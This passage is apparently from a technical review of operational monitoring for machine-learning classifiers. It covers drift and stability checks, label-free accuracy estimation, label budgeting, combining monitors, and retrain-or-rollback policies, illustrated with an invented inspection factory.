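| Images | Values per image | Images in the sequence | Brute force | k-d tree | k-d tree, 16 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,100 | 20,000 | 3.7 ms | 6.1 ms | 1.9 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,100 | 20,000 | 5.5 ms | 32 ms | 9.7 ms |
| ImageNet | 150,500 | 10,000 | 260 ms | 7,730 ms | 620 ms |

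The ImageNet test needed at least 64 gigabytes of memory, while the others ran on a laptop. In a separate test with 10.5 million records of 12 or 24 values each, decision diagrams were fastest when the records had few values and ε was large.

Networks trained to resist attacks caused fewer conflicts. The rate fell from 0.948 to 0.196 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.767 to 0.186 on ImageNet, but only from 0.344 to 0.316 on CIFAR-100. The paper labels these as percentages, but they are probably fractions, since an undefended network normally changes its answer under almost every such attack. Gupta and colleagues also monitored models that make decisions about people, where a conflict means that two similar people were treated differently. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, one model had conflicts on 55.4% of decisions, and a version trained to be fair still had them on 40.6%.

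Clemont finds every conflict that fits the definition, but it can find one only if a near-duplicate appears. The image tests included near-duplicates by design. In the factory, photographs of two different parts would rarely match closely in every pixel, so a monitor that compared pixels would raise few alarms even if the classifier were very fragile. Gupta and colleagues also compared images by their content, using 384 numbers that a separate network computes for each image. In most of those tests, stronger corruption led to fewer alarms. Gupta and colleagues suspect that a badly corrupted image no longer counts as similar to the original, so a change of label is no longer a conflict. The monitor may therefore become less sensitive as the images get worse.

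A conflict also doesn't show which decision is wrong, or whether either is. If the two photographs show equally sound parts, one of the labels must be wrong, and it may be the older one. If a scratch is just below the factory's limit in one photograph and just above it in the other, both labels may be right.

### Fragile inputs and fragile batches

For a sample-wise check, the monitor compares each prediction's stability, estimated distance or certified radius with a threshold, and the controller refers fragile predictions to a person. How many to refer depends on the costs. Under the weld competition's costs, an "OK" answer is worth referring if the weld has more than about a 1 in 150 chance of being defective. Engineers can use labelled reference images to find the stability level at which "OK" answers reach that risk.

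For a batch-wise check, the monitor counts the fragile predictions. If 4% of the factory's reference predictions are fragile, a batch of 500 normally contains about 20, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A batch with 36 would be more than three and a half standard deviations above normal, even though each of those 36 parts might look ordinary. The photographs may have moved closer to the decision boundary, as they might when a lamp fades or when more parts have borderline scratches. The alarm alone is not enough to identify the cause, and the number of errors may not have risen.

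A fall in the number of fragile predictions can also be a warning. If the lamp became so dim that the classifier labelled every part "sound", the predictions would become very stable. The batch test should therefore detect both rises and falls.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) contrasts ordinary testing, which measures average performance, with adversarial testing, which looks for the worst case among the allowed changes. An attacker may not need to know how the model works, because watching its answers to repeated queries can be enough.

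Random noise is a poor test for the worst case. If a small colour photograph lies 0.5 from a flat decision boundary, noise with σ = 0.25 changes the image by a total of about 14, but so little of that change is towards the boundary that only 2.3% of noisy copies cross it. Twenty noisy copies would all get the same label 63% of the time. An attacker who knew the right direction could change the label with an alteration just over 0.5, about a 28th the size of the noise.

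A certified radius covers changes to the input in every direction, but only up to that radius. A stability check may catch an attack that has pushed an image just across the decision boundary, where the new label is also fragile, but an attacker who knows about the check can push the image further to avoid detection.

### Stable and wrong

A classifier that always predicts the same class is perfectly stable. No perturbation changes its prediction, it has no decision boundary, and Clemont would never detect a conflict in its history. According to the European Trustworthy AI Foundation, 98.6% of the welds in Renault's dataset are sound, so a classifier that always predicted "OK" would be 98.6% accurate and miss every defective weld.

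In the competition, a classifier that always answered "OK" would cost an average of about 42 per weld, and one that always answered "unknown" about 20, while a perfect classifier would cost less than 1. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* avoids rewarding such constant answers by measuring how accurate the classifier remains under perturbation, rather than how often its answer stays the same. The organisers checked that "always OK" gets a very low score. A monitor in operation has no labels, so it can measure only whether the answer stays the same.

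Less extreme classifiers have the same weakness. A collision-avoidance network would pass the symmetry test CEA-List used if it chose the wrong manoeuvre on one side and the mirror image of that manoeuvre on the other. Stability doesn't reveal concept drift either, because a tighter limit on scratches would change the correct labels for some photographs without changing any photograph's distance from the classifier's boundary.

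Engineers can measure how much this matters by computing the stability of the errors in their labelled reference data. If 15 of the factory's 40 daily errors keep their label in all 20 noisy copies, a stability threshold can catch those 15 only by also rejecting every equally stable prediction, including most of the correct ones.

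## Can a monitor tell that accuracy has fallen when labels are missing?

A monitor without labels can't tell that accuracy has fallen unless we assume something about what has changed. Suppose each part in the invented factory has two halves that meet at a seam. Until yesterday the customer accepted a gap of up to 0.3 mm at the seam, but the limit is now 0.2 mm. Of today's 2,000 parts, 60 have a gap between the two limits. The classifier still labels all 60 sound, which is now wrong. With its usual 40 errors, that makes 100 for the day, so its error rate has risen from 2% to 5%.

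The camera takes the same photographs, and the classifier gives the same predictions with the same uncertainty and stability. A monitor without labels uses only the live inputs, the component and the stored reference data to decide whether to raise an alarm. None of these depends on the new limit, so an alarm is equally likely under both limits. If the monitor raises an alarm on 5% of batches under the old limit, it also does so under the new one. Its detection rate therefore equals its false alarm rate, however many photographs it collects. This applies to every label-free method, including D3M.

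Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without live labels, an engineer can work out the live accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if some assumption about the shift leaves exactly one possible live P(y | x). This holds even if the engineer knows the reference distribution P(x, y) and the live input distribution P(x) perfectly. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) has a related result for prediction sets. Without live labels, a method may have to include unneeded labels in the sets to guarantee that they contain the right answer at a stated rate for each class.

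### The same inputs with two error rates

Even an engineer who rules out concept drift may not get a single estimate of the model's accuracy. Suppose, as before, that 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients cough, and that a crude model predicts pneumonia for everyone who coughs. In the reference data, 20% of patients have pneumonia, 24% cough, and the model is wrong for 12%. The share of patients who cough then rises to 45%.

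If pneumonia has become more common but causes the same symptoms (label shift), half the patients must now have it, and the error rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. If instead other doctors have begun to refer patients because they cough (covariate shift), a coughing patient is still as likely to have pneumonia as before, and the error rate is 17.9%. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so no method can estimate the error rate correctly in both.

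The second figure comes from **importance weighting**, which weights each labelled reference case by how much more or less common its input has become. Coughing patients get a weight of 0.45/0.24, or about 1.9, and the others 0.55/0.76, or about 0.7. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on estimating performance has mostly relied on strong assumptions of this kind about where a change comes from.

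### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Let c(x) be the highest class probability that the component gives for input x. **Average confidence** treats this number as the probability that the prediction is right:

estimated error rate = average of 1 − c(x) over the live inputs

**Average thresholded confidence** (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, uses labelled reference data to choose a threshold t, such that

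share of reference inputs with c(x) < t = error rate on the reference inputs

The estimate is then

estimated error rate = share of live inputs with c(x) < t

For example, suppose the factory has ten reference photographs, of which the classifier got two wrong, and ten live ones. (Real estimates need many more.)

| Photographs | Confidence, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 |
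| Live | 0.57, 0.65, 0.72, 0.78, 0.84, 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 |

The average live confidence is 0.83, so the estimated error rate is 17%. On the reference photographs, the same method gives 11.8%, but the true rate was 20%. A variant called difference of confidences adds the missing 8.2 points to the live estimate, raising it to 25.2%. For ATC, the threshold is 0.80 because two of the ten reference photographs fall below it, which matches their 20% error rate. Four live photographs fall below it, so the ATC estimate is 40%.

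The three estimates differ because each method relies on a different assumption. Average confidence assumes that the classifier is calibrated on the live data. Difference of confidences assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays constant. ATC assumes that the share of predictions below t still matches the error rate, although those predictions don't have to be the wrong ones.

The Telegram classifier in the study by Shakhovska and colleagues breaks the first two assumptions. In January it was underconfident, with a mean uncertainty of 21.2% and a measured error rate of 13.4%. In May its mean uncertainty was 24.2% and its error rate 34.6%, so an accuracy estimate based on average confidence would have been about ten points too high. Subtracting January's 7.8-point gap would have lowered the May error estimate to 16.4%, less than half the true rate.

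Another approach is to count how often a second network disagrees with the component. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, object that two networks with the same design and training data may make the same mistakes, which the count would miss. Their method instead compares a radar detector's outputs with the class proportions in its training data. If 5% of the training echoes were targets and the detector now reports targets in 15% of echoes, at least 10% of its answers must be wrong, provided that targets are no more common than before. Under the assumption behind black-box shift detection, the same rise would mean that targets have become more common and that the detector works as well as before.

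### How far off the estimates are

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026), published in October, contains some of the most recent error figures. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence scores separately for each predicted class, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It then averages the results of three estimation methods.

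They tested it on two sets of small colour photographs, each with 95 artificial corruptions, and on skin-lesion images from seven collections other than the one used for training. In both photograph collections, the training data contained far more images of some classes than of others. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points:

| Images | Average confidence | ATC | MOVAL |
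|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 32.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 46.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 20.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 |

Over all three tasks, MOVAL's average error was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. That is close enough to detect a 20-point drop in a classifier's accuracy. It would not let the factory detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, unless the estimates were much closer for a classifier that is rarely wrong. MOVAL also combines different methods for different tasks and measures, and an operator would have to choose the combination without knowing the live errors.

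MOVAL's estimates of other measures were much worse, off by an average of 15.8 points for recall (which doctors call sensitivity) and 24.1 points for precision. Hospitals often care more about these two measures than about accuracy.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how images are taken, such as a switch to a new scanner. They warn against relying on it when the labelling standard changes, when the patients come from a different population, or when a severe shift changes how confidence relates to correctness. Changes in class proportions can also cause large errors. When the photographs came only from the two rarest of ten classes, estimates with a separate adjustment for each class were off by 21.7 points on average, and estimates without one by 27.0. The researchers recommend checking a small labelled sample in doubtful cases, and treating wide disagreement between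 different confidence scores as a warning that the shift may be severe.

A comparison on 18 test sets found larger errors for ATC and the best methods, but smaller ones for average confidence. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured an average error of 12.3 points for average confidence, 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for the best earlier method. Their own method, FRAP, averaged 6.5. FRAP also uses CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and their captions. It blends CLIP's class probabilities with those of the monitored model, giving more weight to the more confident of the two, and scores each prediction by its agreement with the blend. It then sets a threshold on these scores as ATC does.

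The outside model explains only part of the improvement, because FRAP's error still averaged 8.1 points with random answers in place of CLIP's. The best method also varied between test sets, and an operator without labels can't tell which method will be best on their data. On handwritten digits, average confidence was off by 2.0 points and FRAP by 12.4. On corrupted photographs from 100 classes, average confidence was off by 21.3 points, ATC by 19.5 and FRAP by 11.4.

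### Testing whether the loss is tolerable

An operator may not need an exact accuracy figure, only evidence that accuracy hasn't fallen by more than a margin m. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turn this into a test:

1. For each prediction, compute twelve signals from the component's outputs, such as the highest probability, the entropy and the gap between the two highest raw scores.
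2. On labelled data kept out of training, fit a logistic regression that turns the signals into a probability that the prediction is right.
3. Average this probability over a separate test set and over the unlabelled live data.
4. Return "suitable" if a statistical test shows that the live average is no more than m below the test average. Otherwise return "inconclusive".

The test assumes that the loss is too large until the data show otherwise, much like the equivalence tests for drift. "Inconclusive" can therefore mean that accuracy has fallen or that there are too few live data. At the 5% level, the filter should wrongly return "suitable" at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the estimated probabilities are right on average on the live data, or if engineers know how far off they are. Unlabelled data can't establish either condition.

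Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small live sample from time to time. Let Δ be the average estimated probability of being right minus the actual accuracy. The corrected margin is

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_live

Suppose m is 3 points and the estimate is accurate on the test set. On 200 labelled live parts, the estimated accuracy is 95% and the measured accuracy is 92%, so Δ_live is 3 points and m′ is zero. The filter must now show that the estimated accuracy has not fallen at all. With 200 labels, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the correction is rather uncertain.

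In the main experiment, a network classified satellite images by land use, and the filter used a margin of zero and no correction. The filter never returned "suitable" in the roughly 8,400 trials, out of nearly 29,000, where accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the live images than on the test images. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher, the filter returned "suitable" in over 80% of trials. These results are encouraging, but the trials are far from independent because they recombine only 46 sets of live images and three trained networks. Pouget and colleagues also limit the method to covariate shift, so it would not detect the factory's new gap limit.

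### A second model that predicts errors

The method of Amoukou and colleagues monitors continuously for harmful shifts. It uses a second model, trained on labelled data, to predict how large the component's error is on each input. The predictions don't need to be very accurate, as long as inputs with large errors usually rank above those with small ones.

Engineers use further labelled data to choose a threshold for the predicted error, above which the method flags an input. They look for a threshold that flags as many of the real errors as possible while keeping mistaken flags below a set share of all flags, such as 20%. In operation, the method tracks the share of inputs flagged so far and relies on the inequality

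share of real errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged by mistake

The last term is unknown in operation without labels, so the method uses its value from the reference data. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the right-hand side exceeds the normal error rate plus a tolerance. The bound holds at all times simultaneously, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with labels.

The limit on false alarms holds only if the average share of inputs flagged by mistake never rises above its reference level. Suppose the factory's second model normally flags 1.5% of parts, 0.3% by mistake. If the flagged share rises to 4%, the method subtracts the 0.3% and estimates that at least 3.7% of predictions are wrong. But a faded lamp might make the second model flag many correct predictions. If mistaken flags rose to 2.5%, only 1.5% of parts would be correctly flagged, and the alarm could be false.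 Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their tests, but an operator can't check for violations without labels.

They also developed a more sensitive version, which estimates the share of all inputs that are both flagged and wrong and compares it with the same share in the reference data. On four tabular datasets, it detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have identified as harmful if it had used labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, with predicted errors substituted for real ones, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

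The researchers created these shifts by removing most of one group from the component's training data and then including the group again in operation. They apparently left the group in the second model's training data, so that model could learn where the component was weak. A shift would be harder to detect if it involved a group that neither model had seen. The researchers also tested the method on real differences in US census data, training income classifiers on one state at a time and applying them to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

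### What a few labels buy

If inspectors label randomly chosen parts, the monitor can measure the error rate directly and needs no assumption about the type of shift. The number of labels required for one fixed test is approximately

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ the raised one. The number 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 2% to 4%, n is about 390. At 40 labels a day, the factory would need ten days. A rise to 10% takes only about 40 labels, but a rise to 3% takes about 1,400.

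The parts that inspectors label must be a random sample. In the first example of the factory's monitor, 20 of the 118 parts it rejected each day were real errors. Inspectors who labelled only those parts would measure an error rate of 17% when the true rate was 2%, and they would miss every error the monitor accepted.

### Correcting a model's labels with real ones

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed with prediction-powered risk monitoring. A second model labels a large number of live inputs, and people label a few others. The estimated error rate is

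disagreement on the unlabelled inputs + (true error rate − disagreement) on the labelled inputs

where disagreement is the share of inputs on which the component and the second model give different labels. Suppose the factory's classifier disagrees with a larger model on 90 of 1,500 unlabelled photographs, or 6%. On 100 parts that inspectors have labelled, it disagrees with the larger model on five and is actually wrong on four. The correction is 4% − 5% = −1%, and the estimate is 5%.

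This estimate is right on average, however poor the second model is, because both groups are random samples of the same live data and the two disagreement terms cancel. The limit on false alarms therefore holds whatever the quality of that model's labels. It does require a random labelled sample at every step, so it would fail if people labelled only the easy cases.

A poor second model makes the estimate less precise, so the method multiplies both disagreement terms by a weight η. The best value depends on how strongly disagreement and real errors vary together. If they are unrelated, η should be zero, which leaves only the real labels. With the best weight,

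variance = variance with real labels alone × (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

where ρ is the correlation between disagreement and real errors, n is the number of labelled inputs and N the number of unlabelled ones. With 15 unlabelled inputs for each labelled one, a correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance by 46%, so about 210 labels would do the work of 390. A correlation of 0.3 saves only 8%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on photographs with gradually increasing noise, using 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. The average error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the real labels did so at about step 800. A label-free monitor raised no alarm during the test.

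The gain was smaller for a language model that answered questions. The error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. The alarm came sooner with better labelling models. Across five labelling models, the average time to an alarm ranged from 509 steps for a small open model to 450 for GPT-4.1.

The component can't serve as its own second model when the monitor simply counts errors, because it never disagrees with itself. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a loss that depends on the component's probabilities. The alarm then came at step 760 instead of 790 without a second model.

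### Deciding when to buy labels

Unlabelled inputs can also help an operator decide when to pay for labels. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) assumes that a change in the inputs can never justify an alarm, because the error rate may still be acceptable, but that it can trigger a period in which people label every input. The alarm then depends only on a betting score computed from those labels, like the one in an e-process.

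Let b be the share of inputs that the operator can afford to label in normal conditions. Any rule that decides when to request labels from earlier labels alone may have to wait for its next label before it can notice anything. Cao proves that, when labels are scarce, its worst-case delay is at least about

ln A / h + 1/b

where A sets the limit on false alarms (a chance of at most m/A within the first m inputs). The evidence per labelled input is h = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ)), where τ is the highest acceptable error rate and r the new one. If the harmful change also shifts the inputs, a rule triggered by the inputs can reduce the delay to about ln A / h.

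For τ = 2% and r = 4%, h is about 0.0079. If A is one million, ln A / h is about 1,740 labelled inputs. This is far more than 390 because the monitor runs continuously with a much stricter limit on false alarms. At a label rate of 1%, the input trigger saves at least another 100 inputs.

Cao's experiments with practical rules showed a much larger saving. One used US census data and a model trained in California to predict income. The input trigger watched for changes in the average inputs. The labels-only rules labelled every input until the results looked reassuring, then paused. For three harmful shifts to other states, the delays were:

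| Normal label budget | Delay with the input trigger, in inputs | Delay of the fastest labels-only rule, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,063 to 2,030 | 3.4 to 3.6 |
| 0.5% | 1,131 to 2,118 | 5.7 to 5.9 |
| 0.2% | 1,245 to 2,230 | 12.2 to 12.9 |

The trigger does not help when the error rate rises but the inputs stay the same, as with the factory's gap limit. In one such test, on predicting travel times with a 0.2% budget, it led to no alarm within 200,000 inputs in any of 500 runs. A labels-only rule missed the change in 2 runs, and a hybrid that split the budget between the two missed it in 49.

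The trigger can request many labels even when a change in the inputs is harmless. The average inputs in Washington, D.C. and South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts. The income model's error rate was 17.1% in California and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota, but it fell to 14.9% in Washington, D.C. The trigger still requested more than 99% of the labels in Washington, D.C., because the budget limits requests only while the inputs look like the reference data. In the factory, it could request labels for all 2,000 parts a day from an inspector who can re-examine 100. With a cap of 100 labels a day, collecting the 1,740 labels in the example would take more than 17 days.

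## How should the signals be combined, and what should follow an alarm?

A monitor in the invented factory could check how unusual each photograph is, how uncertain the classifier is about it and how easily the prediction changes. Engineers have to decide which combinations of these signals should raise an alarm, and what the controller or a person should do next.

### Combining verdicts on one input

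Suppose three sample-wise monitors, one for each signal, each catch half of the classifier's 40 daily errors and wrongly reject 5% of its 1,960 correct predictions. If the monitors are independent and any one of them can reject a prediction, the false alarm rate is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

Other rules give very different results:

| Rule | False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Errors caught per day |
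|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 5% | 98 | 20 |
| Any of the three | 14.3% | 280 | 35 |
| At least two of the three | 0.7% | 14 | 20 |
| All three | 0.01% | 0.2 | 5 |

**Any alarm counts** is the natural rule when a missed error is very expensive, but it would send 315 parts a day to an inspector who can re-examine only 100. In the runway experiment, any of three monitors could reject an image, and together they wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images. To keep the combined false alarm rate at 5%, the factory's engineers would have to cut each monitor's rate to 1.7%, and each monitor would then catch fewer errors.

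**Requiring all three monitors to agree** suits drastic actions such as stopping the production line, but one monitor that misses a problem can prevent the alarm even if the other two detect it. For example, if the classifier is confidently wrong about a new type of bracket, the uncertainty monitor accepts the prediction and there is no alarm.

**Checks in series** save computation. If each check can reject the input, the verdicts match those of the any-alarm rule, but later checks skip inputs that have already been rejected. Engineers can also use a fast check to select inputs for a slower one. If the factory made 20 noisy copies of only the 100 most uncertain photographs each day, it would need 2,000 extra model runs instead of 40,000. An input is then rejected only if both checks flag it, so confident errors are missed because they never reach the stability check.

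**A learned score** replaces the fixed rule with a model that estimates the probability of error from all the signals, as SPROUT's random forest does. The model can give more weight to the more reliable signals, but it needs many labelled errors for training, and a new kind of fault may change how the signals relate to errors.

Engineers who combine probabilities by hand can easily count the same evidence twice. At an error rate of 2%, an alarm from one of the factory's monitors raises the probability of an error to 17%. A second alarm raises it to 67% if the monitors are independent, but leaves it at 17% if the second monitor just repeats the first.

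### When monitors fail together

The table assumes the signals are independent, which is unlikely when they come from the same network. In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several safeguards at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics and related fields, warns that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power supplies.

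Suppose the classifier is confident and stable on 10 of its 40 daily errors, and its internal values look ordinary, so all three monitors miss them. Each monitor catches two thirds of the other 30, or half of all 40. Together, the three miss about 11 errors a day, compared with 5 if their misses were independent. Adding a fourth monitor that reads the same network would hardly help, because no such monitor can catch 10 of those 11.

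A light sensor beside the lamp would be more independent, since it would use neither the camera nor the network. It would detect a fading lamp even if the classifier remained confident, but it couldn't detect a misread scratch.

Engineers can measure how much the monitors' misses overlap by counting the labelled errors that every monitor misses. They should repeat the count on degraded images, because monitors that miss different errors on clean images may miss the same ones on noisy images. Valentin and colleagues also note that a model may fail to find the features it needs even when an input is well inside the operational design domain and causes no disagreement in an ensemble.

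### Reading a pattern of alarms

Combining everything into one verdict discards information about the cause. The pattern across a batch can suggest where an engineer should look first:

| Pattern | Possible causes | Next checks |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, but normal uncertainty and stability | A harmless change, a different mix of parts, or a change that makes the classifier confidently wrong | Check the data feed and planned changes, then label a random sample |
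| Higher uncertainty, but no drift alarm | More borderline parts, a drift test that is too weak, or a change to the model or uncertainty module | Compare software versions, test larger batches and split them by supplier |
| More fragile predictions, but neither drift nor higher uncertainty | Photographs closer to the decision boundary, a less robust model version, or an attack | Inspect the fragile photographs and repeat the robustness test |
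| All three signals | A faulty sensor or an unfamiliar kind of part | Inspect the camera and the raw photographs before considering retraining |
| More errors in a labelled sample, but no alarms | Concept drift or a mistake in the labels | Compare the old and new labelling rules and label some old examples again |

These are hypotheses to check, not diagnoses. Several faults can produce the same pattern, and two can occur together.

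*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* shows how much a wrong guess about the cause of a shift can matter, using a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because customers are using the service less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also fall because a failed database join has filled in zeros for active customers. Retraining or recalibration may help in the first case, but in the second the join has to be repaired.

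The researchers simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score without live labels. Importance weighting, which assumes the customers have changed, was off by 0.01 when they had and by 0.16 when the join had failed. A method that assumes only the recording has changed was off by 0.05 when the join had failed and by 0.41 when the customers had changed. When both causes were present, importance weighting was off by 0.11 and the other method by 0.36. Assuming that the score had not changed was more accurate than either, with an error of 0.06.

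### Alert fatigue and missing context

If the factory ran 20 separate drift tests at the 5% level on each of its four daily batches, it would get an average of four false alarms a day. Investigating them at half an hour each would take two hours a day, probably enough to cause alert fatigue.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies to find out what information beyond inputs, predictions and labels can help with monitoring. Its example is a sudden fall in page visits by younger users. The cause could be harmless, such as a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers. But a competitor's sale might have changed younger users' behaviour and made retraining necessary, or a change in the database format might have corrupted the data. The drift alarm is the same in all three cases, so an engineer can distinguish them only by consulting sources such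 as the marketing calendar and the pipeline's error logs.

This knowledge is often hard to find. Leest and colleagues report that engineers use their own judgement to write rules, such as raising an alarm when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, and may record the reasons only in chat messages or personal notes. Other teams then have to work out the reasons again. The review cites evidence that knowing where data came from, or how the variables affect one another, can cut debugging from days to hours.

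For the factory's brightness check, a useful record would contain the lower limit of 0.30, the robustness test used to justify it, the normal range for each product, the dates of lamp changes and the name of the person who handles alarms. An engineer could then see whether an alarm coincided with a new lamp. Grouping alarms that start together would also help, because one faded lamp can trigger the brightness, uncertainty and stability checks.

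The review mainly organises existing methods into a common scheme, with 20 recurring patterns. It doesn't show how many false alarms a factory would avoid by keeping such records.

### Responding to one input

The controller has little time to investigate a single rejected prediction. It can discard the prediction, use a simpler fallback or ask a person.

Discarding a prediction is safe only if the system can manage without it. The factory can set a part aside, but a robot that is balancing or carrying a load may cause harm by stopping abruptly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends choosing the transition with the least risk for the task instead of assuming that stopping is always safe.

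A fallback might be a hand-written rule that treats any part with a long dark line as faulty. It would reject more good parts than the classifier, but engineers could test its limits more easily. The fallback should not depend on whatever has failed. If the camera is out of focus, a simpler program that reads the same photograph may fail too.

A person can help only if they have enough time, information and authority to intervene. Under the any-alarm rule, the factory's inspector would fall behind by 215 parts a day. The controller would need a rule for a full queue, such as slowing the line, because passing the extra parts unchecked would defeat the purpose of the monitor.

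### Responding to a change in the component

A lasting problem leaves time for a larger response. An **alert** prompts someone to investigate while the component keeps running. A **rollback** restores an earlier version of the model, which helps if a recent update caused the problem but not if a lamp has faded.

**Recalibration** changes how the model's scores translate into probabilities. The pneumonia predictor gave a coughing patient a probability of about 0.8% when 0.1% of patients had the disease. If that share rises to 5% and the symptoms stay the same, engineers can multiply the predicted odds by about 53 to get the correct probability of about 30% without retraining. They must then update the uncertainty module's thresholds, since a score that used to be unusual may now be common.

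**Retesting robustness** means repeating the degradation tests on recent labelled images. Suppose the factory's error rate now reaches 3% at a brightness of 0.33 instead of 0.30. The robustness module passes the new limit to the monitor, which then rejects photographs it used to accept.

**Retraining** affects both modules because it changes the network's confidence scores, internal values and decision boundaries. Engineers need to recalibrate the new network's uncertainty, repeat the robustness tests and rebuild any boxes or distance measures. If they keep the old reference values, the monitor may raise alarms just because the network is new. They should store the monitor's settings with each model version so that a rollback restores both.

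Retraining on corrupted data can make matters worse. In the streaming example, a model retrained after the join failed would learn from many active customers whose recorded activity was zero, so it would treat zero activity as a weaker sign that a customer will cancel. Once engineers repaired the join, the model would underestimate the risk of cancellation for customers who really had stopped using the service.

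### A framework for choosing the response

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, turn this choice into a set of rules. Their framework retrains the model only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. Labels are available for at least 70% of the training window.
3. Accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points from its level before the drift.

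The framework alerts a person when an alarm occurs but labels are scarce or the loss is small. It also sends alerts for weaker signs of trouble.

A retrained model must pass a two-stage trial. It first handles 20% of the inputs until 300 of them have labels, then all inputs until another 600 have labels. The framework rolls back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, does worse than always predicting the most common class, or receives corrupted inputs for a sustained period.

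To replace the old model permanently, the new one must also do better on the inputs that only one of them gets right. If n₁ is the number that only the new model gets right and n₀ the number that only the old one does, the score is

z = (n₁ − n₀) / √(n₁ + n₀)

and it must be at least 1. A result of 56 to 44 gives z = 1.2, so the new model stays. A result of 54 to 46 gives 0.8, and the old one returns. This is a lenient standard, which a new model that was no better would meet about 16% of the time.

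After a rollback for poor accuracy, the framework blocks retraining for 1,500 inputs unless accuracy drops severely. After a rollback for corruption, it blocks retraining until 200 consecutive inputs look clean, up to a maximum of 5,000 inputs.

### How well the rules worked

The researchers tested the framework on eight public data streams, including electricity prices, flights and insect sensors, and on five streams with artificial drift or corruption. They scored each policy by its correct predictions minus penalties for its actions, with the penalty for retraining measured in prediction errors.

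When each retrain was penalized as much as one error, simpler policies with frequent retraining had or tied for the best average score on all 13 streams. The framework beat immediate retraining after each drift alarm on only three streams. Removing the trial, and with it any chance of rollback, improved the framework's score on 11 streams, so the trial evidently rejected many new models that would have helped.

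A retrain usually costs far more than one error, and Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that their planned range of costs was too low. On four streams, the framework beat immediate retraining, scheduled retraining and no retraining when a retrain cost as much as roughly 240 to 960 errors. On the other nine, they found no cost range in which it reliably beat all three.

The framework did avoid many early retrains. Over 30 runs on a stream with one abrupt artificial drift, it retrained 60 times before the drift, compared with 510 times for immediate retraining. Some of those 510 retrains may have been justified, because the original electricity data also drift.

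The corruption results don't support the case for rollback. On flight data, the framework made about 22,800 fewer correct predictions than immediate retraining when the corruption was obvious, and about 25,800 fewer when it was subtle. But it made about 28,700 fewer on the same data with no added corruption, so corruption probably wasn't the main reason. The researchers attribute the shortfall to smaller training sets and a decision tree that handled flight numbers badly. The corruption also lasted until the end of the stream, so the test didn't measure how a model trained on bad data would perform once the corruption was fixed.

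The researchers later built a stream in which real drift began soon after a period of corruption. The framework was ready to retrain in all 30 runs and reached 67.0% accuracy. A version that always waited 5,000 inputs after a rollback was still blocked from retraining when the drift began, and reached 62.5%. They designed this stream to show the benefit after an earlier test had found none, so the result shows only that the benefit is possible.

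The framework assumes that labels arrive after a fixed delay and that costs are known and constant. All the tests used tabular classification, and most used one type of decision tree. Several settings helped on some streams and hurt on others, so a factory would have to tune them on its own data. A full cycle of retraining and trial takes about 6,390 inputs with the default settings, which is too slow if the data change again before it finishes.

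A simpler policy in the comparison retrained after an alarm only if

accuracy lost × inputs expected before the next drift ≥ cost of a retrain, in errors

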